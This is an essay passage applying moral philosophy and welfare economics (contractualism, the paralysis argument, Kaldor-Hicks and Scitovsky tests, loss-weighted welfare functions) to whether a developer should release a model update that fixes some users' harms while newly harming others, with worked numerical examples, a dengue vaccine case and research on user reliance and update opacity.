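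This is an instance of a dilemma that *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes. Contractualists who consider actual outcomes can hardly justify the risks that most public policies create, but if they consider only expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their view differs from cost-benefit analysis. Fried (2015) is more sceptical in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concluding that many of the principles meant to replace adding up harms in effect still add them up, and that applying the rest to ordinary activities that carry some risk would rule out all action.

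Frick accepts that the ex ante view can go too far. In one of his cases, a miner called Jones will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 future workers, lowering each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would save two lives on average, but no future worker has as strong a claim as Jones, so ex ante contractualists would rescue him. With 1,000 future workers, rescuing Jones would lead to 20 more deaths among them on average. Frick thinks that at some number we should let Jones die, and he lets a separate concern for the total loss of life decide such cases. Rüger replies that a theory adds little if its supporters can turn to totals whenever it gives an answer they dislike.

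A developer could face a similar case. Suppose the old version injures only 600 known patients with a rare disease, because it always gives them the wrong dose. An update would cure this fault but expose every other user to a new 0.2% risk of the same injury. It would protect the 600 patients but injure about 2,000 other people. Each patient's complaint is still far stronger than any other user's, so ex ante contractualism on its own would give the new harms much less weight than the unfixed ones in this case. It would require the developer to release the update even though the number of injuries would more than triple.

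### Ignorance that a test could remove

New harms can look random just because nobody has checked who is affected. If the developer never tests dosage questions separately by language, it will see the average risk fall from 0.1% to 0.06% and may conclude that everyone gains. But users of the affected language are in the same danger whether or not the developer runs that test.

Frick considers a vaccine that is certain to fail children with a particular gene. A test could identify these children but would be very expensive. He thinks we may give the vaccine to everyone, because there are justifiable limits to what we must spend to learn more about each child. That defence doesn't cover a developer that could have tested its model cheaply. An A/B test can't count the newly harmed, but it could show that injuries among users of one language had risen from 25 to 225, if the developer looked at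 languages separately.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* points out that whether everyone gains can also depend on how the people are described. A doctor has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient and half a dose is worth 4. The doctor knows that the same two patients are also called Ms Smith, who has arrived first, and Ms Jones, who will come later, but she doesn't know which of them is Alice. If she gives the full dose to whoever came first, Alice and Belinda each have an expected benefit of 5, which is more than the 4 they would each get from sharing. But Ms Smith is sure to get 10 and Ms Jones nothing.

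The paper favours a strict remedy, which says that a policy improves everyone's prospects only if it does so however those people are described. It argues that even contrived descriptions count. The random update may therefore fail too. If the developer is certain that the update will newly harm somebody, then "the first user whom the update newly harms" describes a real person whose prospects get worse. The same reasoning would rule out most changes that harm anyone.

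Rüger thinks that hiding a victim's identity can't make it right to sacrifice her. In his example, a villain will either shoot one hostage dead or permanently disfigure 25 others, and you must choose which. If you can see that the one is Zeta, contractualists say you should save her, since disfigurement is a much smaller harm than death. If the villain instead puts all 26 in opaque boxes, nobody knows which hostage he would shoot. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he disfigures the other 25. An ex ante contractualist must then let him kill, although the person he would shoot is in exactly the same position as before.

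Users of a model can be in the same position as the people in opaque boxes. If a model always gives the same answer to the same request, the new version already contains its mistakes on the day of release, and anyone who types one of the affected questions will get the wrong dose. But Rüger's example is an objection to accepting a grave harm to one person to spare many people small ones. All the injuries in the update case are equally bad, so his objection gives no reason to keep the old version.

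In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) object to the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than any alternative. In their example, two boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. The first medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight, a utility of 0.8 each. The second would leave one boy with perfect sight (1) and the other with severely impaired sight (0.65), and each boy is equally likely to be the lucky one. The second medicine therefore gives both boys a higher expected utility, 0.825. But Teresa thinks it is more important to help whoever would be worse off, so if she knew which boy would be unlucky, she would choose the first medicine, whether it was Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose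 it now, because she already knows what she would decide with full information.

The same reasoning applies to the random update. Suppose the developer could get a list of the 200 people the update would newly harm and the 600 it would help. With a λ of 5, the developer would keep the old version whatever names were on the list, so it should also keep it without the list, even though the update would lower every user's risk. With a λ of 2, it would release the update whatever the names were, so randomness gives no reason to change that decision either.

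Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't argue for a high λ, and they point out that their simplified cases don't involve imposing harm. Their concern for people who end up worst off favours the update, which leaves 600 people injured instead of 1,000. But their argument makes it harder for supporters of a high λ to make an exception for random harms.

There may be an exception if an unequal outcome is less unfair when everyone had the same chance of doing well. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss this view but leave open whether it is correct. If it is, the imagined list of names would have to show that each of the 200 had run the same risk as everybody else. The developer could then consistently give new harms less weight in the random version than in the concentrated one.

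Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also allow that someone acting on behalf of the people affected may have good reason to do what all of them would prefer. In 2009, a US panel advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that doctors shouldn't recommend a test that is expected to be bad for the patient, but that public officials must also consider the women who would die of undetected cancer. A developer choosing a model version for a million users seems more like the officials, though it seems more like the doctor when its model advises one user.

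### An ambulance that doesn't brake

In a case from Frances Kamm's *Morality, Mortality* (1996), a community is thinking of buying an ambulance whose brakes won't work if stopping for a pedestrian would cost the lives of a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in the community is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so buying the ambulance lowers everyone's risk of death. In *The Paralysis Argument* (2019), MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the community to run the ambulance, for the same reason that it would be wrong for a human driver to run someone over to save five others. If they are right, lowering everyone's risk doesn't remove the objection to doing harm.

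One could object that the ambulance replaces a human driver and so must follow the same rules. That would explain the verdict in this case without condemning other policies that lower everyone's risk. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the verdict stays the same if the law requires all vehicles to drive themselves, so the ambulance isn't replacing a human driver, and the community wants this model for some other reason, such as its speed.

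The ambulance is still an imperfect guide to updates, because when it fails to brake, a particular pedestrian dies so that particular patients can live, whereas a wrong dose from the new version saves nobody. The same retraining produces both the fixes and the new mistakes, and the model never chooses between one of the 200 and some of the 600. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that Kamm sees important differences between her ambulance case and the ethics of real driverless cars. Someone could therefore reject the ambulance and accept the random update, on the grounds that the ambulance's design includes a decision to run people over.

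### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen discuss the ambulance as part of an argument against giving extra weight to harms that one does. Suppose you drive to the supermarket. You slightly delay other drivers, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so your trip may cause a different person to be born. That person will drive, have children and affect other people's lives. Over the centuries, your trip may cause thousands of fatal accidents and prevent thousands of others. You have no reason to expect it to cause more than it prevents, or to prevent more than it causes.

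To show why this is a problem, they imagine a pair of magic dice. Rolling them may save a life or kill someone, depending on the total, and you get a dollar either way. Most people who reject consequentialism would say you shouldn't roll, because a chance of saving someone doesn't make up for a similar chance of killing someone else. But driving to the supermarket is much like rolling the dice, because you get a small benefit, such as milk, and may save or kill someone by making the trip. The conclusion of the argument is that you should do as little as possible, because you generally only allow the harms that occur while you sit still.

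The effect on λ is easy to calculate. If the dice are as likely to kill as to save, their break-even value is 1, and any λ above 1 forbids rolling them. For the update, suppose that its unforeseeable effects prevent N further injuries and cause N others. The break-even value is then

(600 + N) / (200 + N).

This is 3 when N is zero. When N is 100,000 it is about 1.004, so even someone who thought a new harm was only 1% worse than an unfixed one would have to reject the update. A slightly favourable balance of side effects wouldn't change that, because on this kind of view, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument notes, causing slightly more benefit than harm is still worse than causing neither.

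MacAskill and Mogensen think the probability at which a harm starts to matter must depend on how bad the harm would be. They attribute to the philosopher James Lenman roughly the view that effects nobody could foresee don't count, and object that it is hard to say what "foreseeable" means. If it means "certain", the view would allow us to endanger people recklessly. If it means "above some fixed probability", we could ignore a risk just below the threshold whether it threatened one person or a million.

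They are also not persuaded that other people's intervening choices make the distant harms someone else's. An arms dealer should refuse to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, they say, even if a competitor would supply the same ones, and the best explanation is that the sale would involve the dealer in doing harm. They also reject the idea that the chain of events is too long and obscure to count as doing harm. You have killed someone if you press a button on a mysterious machine and she dies as a result, even if millions of hidden steps come in between.

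The argument has less force when both options involve doing something. The developer of a hosted model affects the future just as unpredictably by running the old version for another month as by running the new one. If both count as doing something, the unforeseeable harms are of the same kind on each side, and the developer has no reason to expect more of them from one version than the other. The developer can therefore leave them out and compare the 600 with the 200. The argument is instead a challenge to running any model at all. It applies more strongly to a developer deciding whether to publish new weights for download, because not publishing them looks more like doing nothing.

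MacAskill and Mogensen don't recommend inaction. They treat the absurd conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumptions behind it, and the response they find most promising is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. Staying at home would then mean giving up the chance to do far more good than harm. Such a duty is hard to accept for people who want to keep ordinary limits on what morality requires. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, is more optimistic about the doctrine of doing and allowing. She argues that an account of harm can inform decisions with long-term consequences, and that the doctrine is well suited to guiding action in the real world.

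A developer could try to avoid the problem by giving extra weight only to harms for which it has some evidence, such as wrong doses in a test, and ignoring unknown effects that are as likely to be good as bad. That would make λ usable. But the good and bad effects of rolling the dice are equally likely too, and refusing to roll them still seems right. So the rule has to distinguish dice that will certainly either kill or save someone from a trip to the shops that may do both many times over, and it isn't obvious how. A strict ban on new harms does worse, since it would forbid nearly every update as soon as anyone considered its indirect effects.

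### Replacing one set of victims with another

The update leaves fewer victims, but 200 of them are new. Kamm judges that a bystander may not turn a trolley from five people towards five others, which suggests that changing who is harmed needs a reason even when the total stays the same. Rüger reaches a similar conclusion about two vaccines, each certain to fail a different 1,000 children. While nobody knows who the children are, he would choose between the vaccines at random. But if we then learned the names of the children our chosen vaccine will fail, Rüger thinks we shouldn't switch, because that would arbitrarily favour them over the children the other vaccine would fail.

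This explains what is wrong with an update that fixes 200 injuries and causes 200 others, without assuming that the new ones are worse. Switching is wrong because it favours some people over others for no reason. If the other vaccine would fail only 600 children, there would be a reason to switch, because 400 more would live. Rüger's children die of a virus, so his case can't settle what to do when the developer harms the new victims. But someone can object to changing victims pointlessly and still think that λ is 1.

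Whether the new victims can complain of being wronged depends on what the developer could have told them beforehand. In the random version, it could have truthfully told each of the 200 that the update made her safer. If it had kept the old model, it could not have said the same to any of the 600. Judged ex ante, the people left unprotected by keeping the old model therefore have the better complaint. In the concentrated version, the developer would have had to tell 50,000 people that it was raising their risk ninefold because the change was good for others. That is much harder to justify to them, even if the developer thinks the lower total justifies the release.

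### The dengue vaccine

Something close to the concentrated version happened with Dengvaxia, Sanofi Pasteur's dengue vaccine. A second dengue infection is often more severe than the first. In people who have never had dengue, the vaccine seems to act like a silent first infection, so their first real infection can be as dangerous as a second. The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren in 2016 and had vaccinated more than 800,000 when Sanofi announced this risk in November 2017. The government then suspended the programme.

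In 2018, Saranya Sridhar and colleagues published a reanalysis of three trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It used blood samples to estimate which participants had caught dengue before vaccination. The figures below give the share of participants aged 9 to 16 who went to hospital with dengue within five years.

| Before vaccination | Without the vaccine | With the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
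| Had already had dengue | 1.88% | 0.38% |
| Had never had dengue | 1.09% | 1.57% |

The increase in this age range was small enough to be due to chance. It was clearer when the researchers included children as young as two. In that larger group, the risk for those never infected rose from 1.87% to 3.06%.

If the figures for ages 9 to 16 are accurate and 80% of 100,000 children have already had dengue, vaccinating all of them would prevent 1,200 hospital stays among the previously infected and add 96 among the rest, a ratio of 12.5 to 1. The two numbers would be equal if only about 24% had already had dengue. A parent who doesn't know her child's history would have good reason to accept the vaccine where dengue is this common, because it would lower the child's overall risk of a hospital stay by about 1.1 percentage points, but she would have good reason to refuse if she knew the child had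 never been infected.

A blood test can tell the two groups apart, though not perfectly. In 2018, the World Health Organization recommended testing people first and vaccinating only those who had already had dengue. If testing wasn't feasible, it said countries could consider vaccinating without a test in areas where at least 80% of children had been infected by age nine. With a perfect test, the 100,000 children would keep all 1,200 benefits and suffer none of the 96 extra hospital stays. A developer that knew which language the new version handled badly could likewise leave that language's 50,000 users on the old one.

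## What does welfare economics say about changes that have losers?

If an update would harm some people and the developer can't keep them on the old version, the developer has to decide whether other people's gains justify those losses. Welfare economists, who study what makes one economic arrangement better than another, have argued about such decisions since the 1930s, because nearly every economic reform also leaves some people worse off.

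### Why the Pareto test rarely gives an answer

A change passes the Pareto test only if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Economists like the test because it doesn't require them to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened people's preferences to thermometers that work on different principles, so there is no obvious way to combine their readings. He conceded that no simple reform would pass the test, since any change in prices helps people on one side of a market and hurts people on the other.

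Updates to widely used models rarely pass either. If an update has a one-in-a-million chance of newly harming any given user, and those chances are independent, then among a million users it has about a 63% chance of newly harming at least one.

The Pareto test can't rank the two versions in the example. The new version fails it, but switching back would harm 600 people, so the old version isn't a Pareto improvement on the new one either. Failing the test is therefore not a reason to keep the old version. Someone who concludes that the old version should stay is relying on a non-worsening principle, a rule that forbids or penalises making anyone worse off than before the change, and has to defend that principle separately.

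### Could the winners pay the losers?

Nicholas Kaldor proposed a more permissive test in 1939, and Hicks developed it the same year. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that a change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper but cost landowners money. He thought that whether the landowners should get any money was a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

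Hicks agreed that compensation isn't always due, but he was uneasy about ignoring it. He wrote that economic progress without compensation had produced a "roll of victims" long enough to discredit sound policies. He advised economists to consider each reform together with a way to compensate the losers, and to count the cost of that compensation.

The update can fail the test even though 600 people gain and 200 lose by the same amount, because the result depends on how much money people would pay or accept. The New Palgrave notes that the most someone would pay for an improvement can differ from the least she would accept to give it up. Suppose each user would pay up to $2,000 to avoid the injury, perhaps because she has little more to spend, but would want $8,000 to put up with it. The 600 would pay $1.2 million in total and the 200 would want $1.6 million, so the update fails. Switching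 back from the new version to the old one would fail too, because the 200 would pay $400,000 and the 600 would want $4.8 million. In this case the test gives the same results as a λ of 4, although nobody chose to give new harms extra weight.

Measuring gains and losses in money also gives more weight to richer people. If the 600 were poor and could pay only $500 each, the update would look worse, though their injuries would be just as bad.

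### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a logical problem with the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change can pass the test, and once society has made the change, reversing it can pass too. This can happen when the change increases the supply of one good and reduces the supply of another.

A small example with fruit can replace Scitovsky's diagram. Adam would trade two pears for an apple, so he scores an apple as 2 and a pear as 1. Eve has the opposite tastes, so she scores an apple as 1 and a pear as 2. Each person's scores show only what that person prefers, so Adam's can't be compared with Eve's.

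| Situation | Adam has | Eve has | Adam's score | Eve's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple year | 1 apple | 3 apples, 1 pear | 2 | 5 |
| Pear year | 1 apple, 3 pears | 1 pear | 5 | 2 |
| Pear year, if Adam gives Eve 2 pears | 1 apple, 1 pear | 3 pears | 3 | 6 |
| Apple year, if Eve gives Adam 2 apples | 3 apples | 1 apple, 1 pear | 6 | 3 |

Moving from the apple year to the pear year helps Adam and hurts Eve. But Adam could give Eve two pears, and both would then be better off than in the apple year, so the move passes the test. Moving back also passes, because Eve could give Adam two apples, which would leave both better off than in the pear year. So by this test, each year is better than the other.

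Scitovsky's remedy was to accept a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. Under that rule, Adam and Eve should stay in whichever year they start. Paul Samuelson later argued for comparing every way of sharing out the fruit in both years. The apple year could give Adam a score as high as 9, but Eve no more than 6. The pear year could give Eve as much as 9, but Adam no more than 6. Neither year is better across all the ways of sharing, so Samuelson's test can't rank them.

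Economists disagree about how much these reversals matter in practice. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, argue that critics have exaggerated the problem. They say that when a change alters what the economy can produce, a reversal requires each situation to allow some combination of goods that the other doesn't, and they think this condition is too narrow to represent real choices. They also claimed that when production possibilities stay the same, reversals require an inferior good, which people buy less of as they get richer. They later published an erratum on that claim, *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*.

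If every injury has the same price no matter who suffers it, the million-user example can't produce a reversal, because it involves only one kind of harm and the new version causes less of it. An update that improves legal answers and worsens medical ones is more like the change from apples to pears.

### Compensating someone for dangerous advice

The Kaldor-Hicks test assumes that some payment would leave each loser as well off as before. DeMartino (2015), in *Harming Irreparably*, objects that this is true of only some harms, since others require an apology or public recognition and some can't be repaired at all. If a user spends two days in hospital after taking a wrong dose, money can cover the bill and her lost wages, but if her kidney fails, money can't restore it.

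If no payment could make up for a death, the test would reject any update known to cause one, however many deaths it prevented, because the people it saved could pay only a limited amount. Economists can avoid this by asking beforehand what each person would want in return for a small extra risk. When new harms are random, nobody would want compensation, because the update lowers everyone's risk. But users of a language that the new version handles badly would want some, since their risk would rise.

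The developer would have to make any actual payments, because the 600 people spared by the update don't know that it spared them. The developer would also have trouble finding the right people to pay. The new version injures 600 other people, 400 of whom would have been injured anyway. If the developer can't tell which 200 were injured because of the update, it has to compensate all 600 to be sure of reaching them. At $10,000 each, that costs $6 million instead of $2 million.

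Who receives compensation also affects which version the developer prefers. If the developer has to pay everyone its model injures, it owes $10 million with the old version and $6 million with the new one, so releasing the update saves $4 million. If it has to pay only people who are worse off because of a change, it owes $2 million if it releases the update and nothing if it keeps the old version.

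Baldwin (1982), in *The Political Economy of Protectionism*, observes that most countries give some help to workers and firms hurt by imports, such as retraining or longer unemployment benefits, but usually not enough to cover their losses. This help also tends to come on top of import restrictions instead of replacing them. If developers behave the same way, the fact that the 200 could be compensated will do little to help them.

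### Economists who give losses extra weight

In *Trade Policy and Economic Welfare* (1974), Max Corden described the conservative social welfare function, a rule much closer to λ. Governments that follow it try to avoid any significant fall in people's real incomes. According to Riassuntini's glossary entry *Conservative social welfare function*, they give low weight to increases in income and very high weight to decreases. This helps explain why they hesitate to remove trade barriers even when the country as a whole would gain. According to *US–Lamb*, an article on American limits on lamb imports, Alan Deardorff used Corden's function in 1987 to analyse safeguards, which protect an industry from a surge in imports.

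The economist Nathan Smith writes this kind of rule as a formula in Open Borders' *The conservative social welfare function*. Society adds up

f(change in person 1's welfare) + f(change in person 2's welfare) + …,

where f is positive for gains and negative for losses, and a loss outweighs an equal gain. If f is 1 for a fixed injury and −λ for a new one, the sum for the update is 600 − 200λ. This is the rule for updates used so far, with λ above 1. Smith suspects that such thinking sustains trade barriers and farm subsidies, but he calls this a hunch and gives no data. He also thinks that it does a lot of damage.

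Corden's rule differs from the doctrine of doing and allowing because it protects people from losses whatever causes them. A government following it would help farmers after a fall in world prices as well as after a change in its own policy. This difference can change whether a developer should release an update. Suppose 150 of the 600 people harmed by the old version were safe until last month, when doctors revised the recommended dose of a drug and the old version's advice became dangerous. If every recent loss has a weight of 4, the unfixed harms count as 1,050 (450 + 150 × 4) and the new ones as 800, so the developer should release the update. If only harms that the developer does by changing versions have that weight, the unfixed harms count as 600 and the new ones as 800, so it should keep the old version.

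Corden also saw the rule as a form of insurance. People who dislike risk benefit from knowing that the government will protect them from large losses. Here that argument favours the new version, because users who wanted insurance against dangerous advice, and didn't know which group they were in, would choose the version that injures 600 people over the old one, which injures 1,000.

Giving priority to people who are badly off can also make losses count for more. One common approach adds up the logarithms of people's incomes. A fall from 100 to 50 then cancels a rise from 100 to 200, so losing 50 matters as much as gaining 100. This extra weight depends on how much people end up with, not on what they had before. In the example, everyone is either safe or equally badly injured, so this approach compares 600 with 200 and gives a λ of 1.

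Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani have studied a principle of non-interference, which builds on John Stuart Mill's idea that society should leave people alone in matters that affect only themselves. Suppose society prefers one policy to another, and then an accident leaves one person worse off under both policies and affects nobody else. Under the principle, if she is still better off with the preferred policy than with the other, her accident shouldn't make society switch. Because a model update affects many people at once, this principle doesn't forbid it, even if it harms new people.

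A limited version of the non-interference principle can even support the update. Combined with the Pareto principle and impartiality, it leads to a rule that first helps the worst-off person, then the next worst-off, and so on. That rule ranks an outcome with 600 injured people above one with 1,000. But any rule that satisfies a more general version of non-interference and also respects unanimous preferences makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

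Impartiality here means that it doesn't matter which person is in which position. An update that fixes 200 injuries and causes 200 others leaves as many people injured as before, so an impartial ranking of outcomes puts updating and not updating level. Anyone with a λ above 1 rejects the update. To defend such a λ, one must argue that some people's positions deserve protection because they held them first.

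### The version that came first

This protection makes the choice depend on the order of release. With a λ of 5, a developer running the old version keeps it, because the update would fix 600 harms but cause 200 new ones that count as 1,000. A competitor that launched a year later with the new version would keep that one, because switching to the old version would fix 200 harms but cause 600 new ones that count as 3,000. The two companies follow the same rule and serve the same number of similar users, but the first injures 400 more people only because it released its first model earlier.

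Any λ above 3 has this effect in the example. Each version fails as a replacement for the other, so whichever came first stays. This is the opposite of Scitovsky's reversal, in which each situation passes as a replacement for the other. Scitovsky's own two-way test also keeps Adam and Eve in whichever situation came first.

Ordinary moral rules also depend on history, although many people would call that dependence arbitrary here. If either Ruth or Omar owned a house, it would be wrong to evict the owner so that the other could live there. Few people think this makes property rights illogical. A defender of a λ above 1 can say that the 200 have a similar claim to the safety they already have.

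The comparison is weak in one way, because Ruth presumably bought the house and has arranged her life around it, while the 200 are safe under the old version because its errors happened to affect other people. Which version was released first might have depended on which training run finished first. The 200 would have a stronger claim if they had made plans that relied on the old version.

Feldstein argued in *On the theory of tax reform* (1976) that someone reforming a tax system has to deal with people who chose their homes and jobs under the old rules, while someone designing one for a new society can simply look for the best system. He also proposed that a fair reform should leave two people equally well off if they would have been equally well off without it.

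The update fails Feldstein's standard, since the 200 were as safe as almost everyone else and would now be injured. But an update that fixed 600 of the 1,000 cases and harmed nobody new would also fail, because the other 400 started in the same position as the 600 and would still be harmed. The standard rules out treating equals differently, even when nobody loses, so it can't justify giving new harms extra weight while accepting that some old ones remain.

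### Ten updates in a row

Defenders of the Kaldor-Hicks test argue that although each change hurts somebody, if society makes many such changes, the people who lose from one will gain from others, until nearly everyone is ahead. DeMartino calls this the Paretian defence because it appeals to gains for all, not just a larger total. He quotes Mitchell Polinsky, who argued in 1972 that if gains and losses fall more or less at random, a person's chance of losing overall can approach zero.

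Suppose each update makes things slightly better for 75% of users and slightly worse for the other 25%. After ten independent updates, each with effects of the same size, only about 2% of users will have lost more often than they gained.

Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino also quotes, asks whether you would rather be born into a society that forbids every innovation that causes anyone a loss and stays at an income of $3 a day, or one that allows such innovations and reaches $137 a day.

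To see whether the defence works for serious harms, let the developer in the running example release ten updates. Each one fixes 60% of the cases that exist at the time, leaves 40% unfixed and newly harms about 200 people chosen at random. If H people are harmed before an update, then the number harmed after it is

0.4H + 200.

| Update | Harms fixed | New harms | People harmed afterwards | Break-even λ |
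|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 200 | 600 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 360 | 200 | 440 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 264 | 200 | 376 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 226 | 200 | 350 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 210 | 200 | 340 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 333 | 1.0 |

The number of people harmed settles near 333, where each update causes as many harms as it fixes. A person-period of harm is one person harmed between one update and the next. Over ten periods, the updates lead to about 3,800 person-periods of harm, compared with 10,000 if the developer had kept the original model. But they also cause about 2,000 new harms.

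A developer with a λ of 2 would release the first update but refuse the second, because the second fixes 360 cases and its new harms count as 400. If later updates were no better, 600 people would remain harmed, for a total of 6,000 person-periods. Combining several updates into one release wouldn't help, because the ratio of fixes to new harms would stay at 1.8. With a λ of 1.5, the developer would stop after two updates, for a total of 4,560 person-periods. With a λ above 3, it would release none. In this example, a small extra weight on new harms gives up much less of the long-run benefit than a large one.

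The later updates also do very little good. Stopping after the fifth would raise the total by only about 30 person-periods and avoid 1,000 new harms. Even someone with a λ of 1 might prefer to stop there, because an update that disrupts a million users has other drawbacks.

The updates don't leave almost everyone better off either. The original 1,000 people go from ten harmed periods each to less than one on average. The other 999,000 were already safe, so they gain nothing, and the updates harm about 2,000 of them at some point. Roughly twice as many people lose as gain, though the losers lose much less on average. The defence can instead be that the updates improve the prospects of anyone who doesn't know which group she is in. She can expect 0.0038 harmed periods with the updates and 0.01 without them.

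Even that promise depends on the new harms falling at random. DeMartino objects that economic losses often fall on the same people repeatedly. In his account, American workers who lost their jobs to trade generally didn't find new ones that paid as well, while investors gained from one reform after another. He acknowledges that he assumes these reforms did harm rather than proving it, but his logical objection doesn't depend on the size of the harms.

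In the earlier example of a language that the new version handles badly, the original model harmed 25 of the language's 50,000 users, which is half the average rate. If every update's 200 new harms fell on that group, the number of its members being harmed at any given time would eventually reach about 333, and almost nobody else would be harmed. Cacioli found that flips cluster by subject, but those results come from single updates to different models, so they don't show whether successive updates to one model keep harming the same people.

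DeMartino also objects that the defence works only if each loss is small enough for later gains to make up for it. Cheaper goods don't compensate a worker who has lost her job and her health. Similarly, better answers from later model updates might outweigh a slightly worse answer about animals, but they can't help someone who has died from a wrong dose.

Permanent injuries can reverse the comparison. Suppose the original model endangers the same 1,000 users throughout. Without updates, it injures all of them in the first period and nobody afterwards. With the updates, 600 people are injured in the first period, and each of the nine later updates injures about 200 more, for a total of 2,400. The later updates can't help people who are already permanently injured, so even a developer with a λ of 1 should release only the first update. If different people ask the dangerous questions in every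 period, the original model injures 10,000 people over the ten periods and the updated models injure about 3,800, so the case for updating is as strong as it first looked.

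## Do people who relied on the old model have a stronger claim?

People plan around what a model does well and badly. A nurse who has found over many months that a model is reliable on children's doses but not on drug interactions will look up the interactions and accept the doses. If an update makes the model reliable on interactions but not on doses, she will keep accepting the doses, even when they are wrong, and looking up interactions she no longer needs to check. An error does less damage when users know about it, and this would be true even if doing harm were no worse than allowing it.

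Reliance on the old model can make a new error injure more people, and those extra injuries belong in the count of harms. It might also give an injured person a stronger complaint about an injury of the same size, which would raise λ. Experiments can measure the extra injuries, but whether the complaint is stronger depends on what people are entitled to expect.

### Learning where a model fails

The best-known experiment comes from the project behind Microsoft Research's example of the doctor with older patients. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game played by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw 150 box-like objects, one at a time, and judged whether each was defective. An AI called Marvin offered a verdict, which was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents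 for accepting a correct verdict and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the computer work out the correct answer, which earned them nothing. Accepting every verdict also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by noticing where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the remaining errors all fell within the old pattern (only small blue squares, for example), so Marvin made no new errors. These workers did better than they would have without an update. For others, Marvin began to misjudge objects it had previously judged correctly, and they did worse than with the old, less accurate Marvin.

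An update can make Marvin more accurate and still cost a worker nearly all her income. A worker who knows exactly where Marvin fails accepts only the 80% of verdicts that are right and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the update moves all the errors to objects on which she trusts Marvin, and she keeps her old habits. She now accepts right verdicts on 65% of objects and wrong ones on 15%, so her average falls to 0.2 cents.

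The loss didn't last, because workers learned the new pattern and their scores settled again. Something similar could happen with medication advice. Suppose a model gives 600 wrong doses a month, and users have learned to check three quarters of them, so 150 people are harmed. An update fixes all 600 but gives 200 other people wrong doses that nobody thinks to check. In the first month, the update causes 50 more injuries than it prevents. Once users have learned to check three quarters of the new errors too, it prevents 100 more injuries than it causes each month. A developer with a λ of 1 can take this into account, and might release the update with a warning about where to be careful.

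Bansal and colleagues also define what it takes for an update to respect a user's habits. An update is locally compatible with a user if, for every input x,

(she trusts the model on x) and (the old answer to x is right) ⇒ (the new answer to x is right).

This requires less than a ban on negative flips, because a flip doesn't count if the user would have checked the answer anyway. It is also closer to what reliance could justify protecting. But a developer with a million users can hardly track what each one trusts, so in practice the developer has to count all flips.

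The game is a poor model of a chatbot in some respects. Workers saw the result of every decision immediately, so they could spot a change quickly. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug twice a year may never find out that the advice got worse. A language model can also fail in many more ways than a rule about blue squares can describe. Both differences suggest that the disruption could last longer with a chatbot than it did in the game. But many people may have no clear idea of where their chatbot goes wrong, in which case an update would make little of their knowledge outdated.

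### Update opacity

Even a user who notices that an answer has changed may be unable to tell whether it improved. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (*Ethics and Information Technology*), calls this update opacity. It occurs when experts can't explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

Hatherley imagines a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before a model update and one after. The model gives them different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and the doctor can't examine what changed. She may accept it because she is tired or because she assumes the latest version must be best. The problem is worst for people who knew the old version well, since newcomers have no expectations to unlearn.

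One objection is that human experts change their minds too, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley grants that this can also cause trouble, as it did when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But small additions to a colleague's knowledge rarely transform her judgement, she affects far fewer decisions than a widely used model does, and she can explain why she changed her mind. A chatbot will give a reason for almost anything, but a new version that explains why its advice differs from the old version's is guessing unless it has some record of how the old one worked.

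Hatherley finds limits to several remedies. Software could try to explain why two versions disagree about a case, but the explanations would be approximate and might make users too confident. Developers could publish "update cards" that list changes in performance, training data and known weaknesses. These would describe the model in general rather than the patient in front of the doctor, and they would be hard to maintain for a model that changes every other day. Both would also give busy people more to read.

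This limits what a developer can achieve by announcing an update. If the developer announces only that the model will change on Monday, the nurse learns that her habits may be out of date, but not which answers she should start checking.

### Grief after an update

Some people rely on a model for company. The app Replika, for example, lets users create an AI friend or partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning, and companions that used to flirt back now responded with "let's change the subject".

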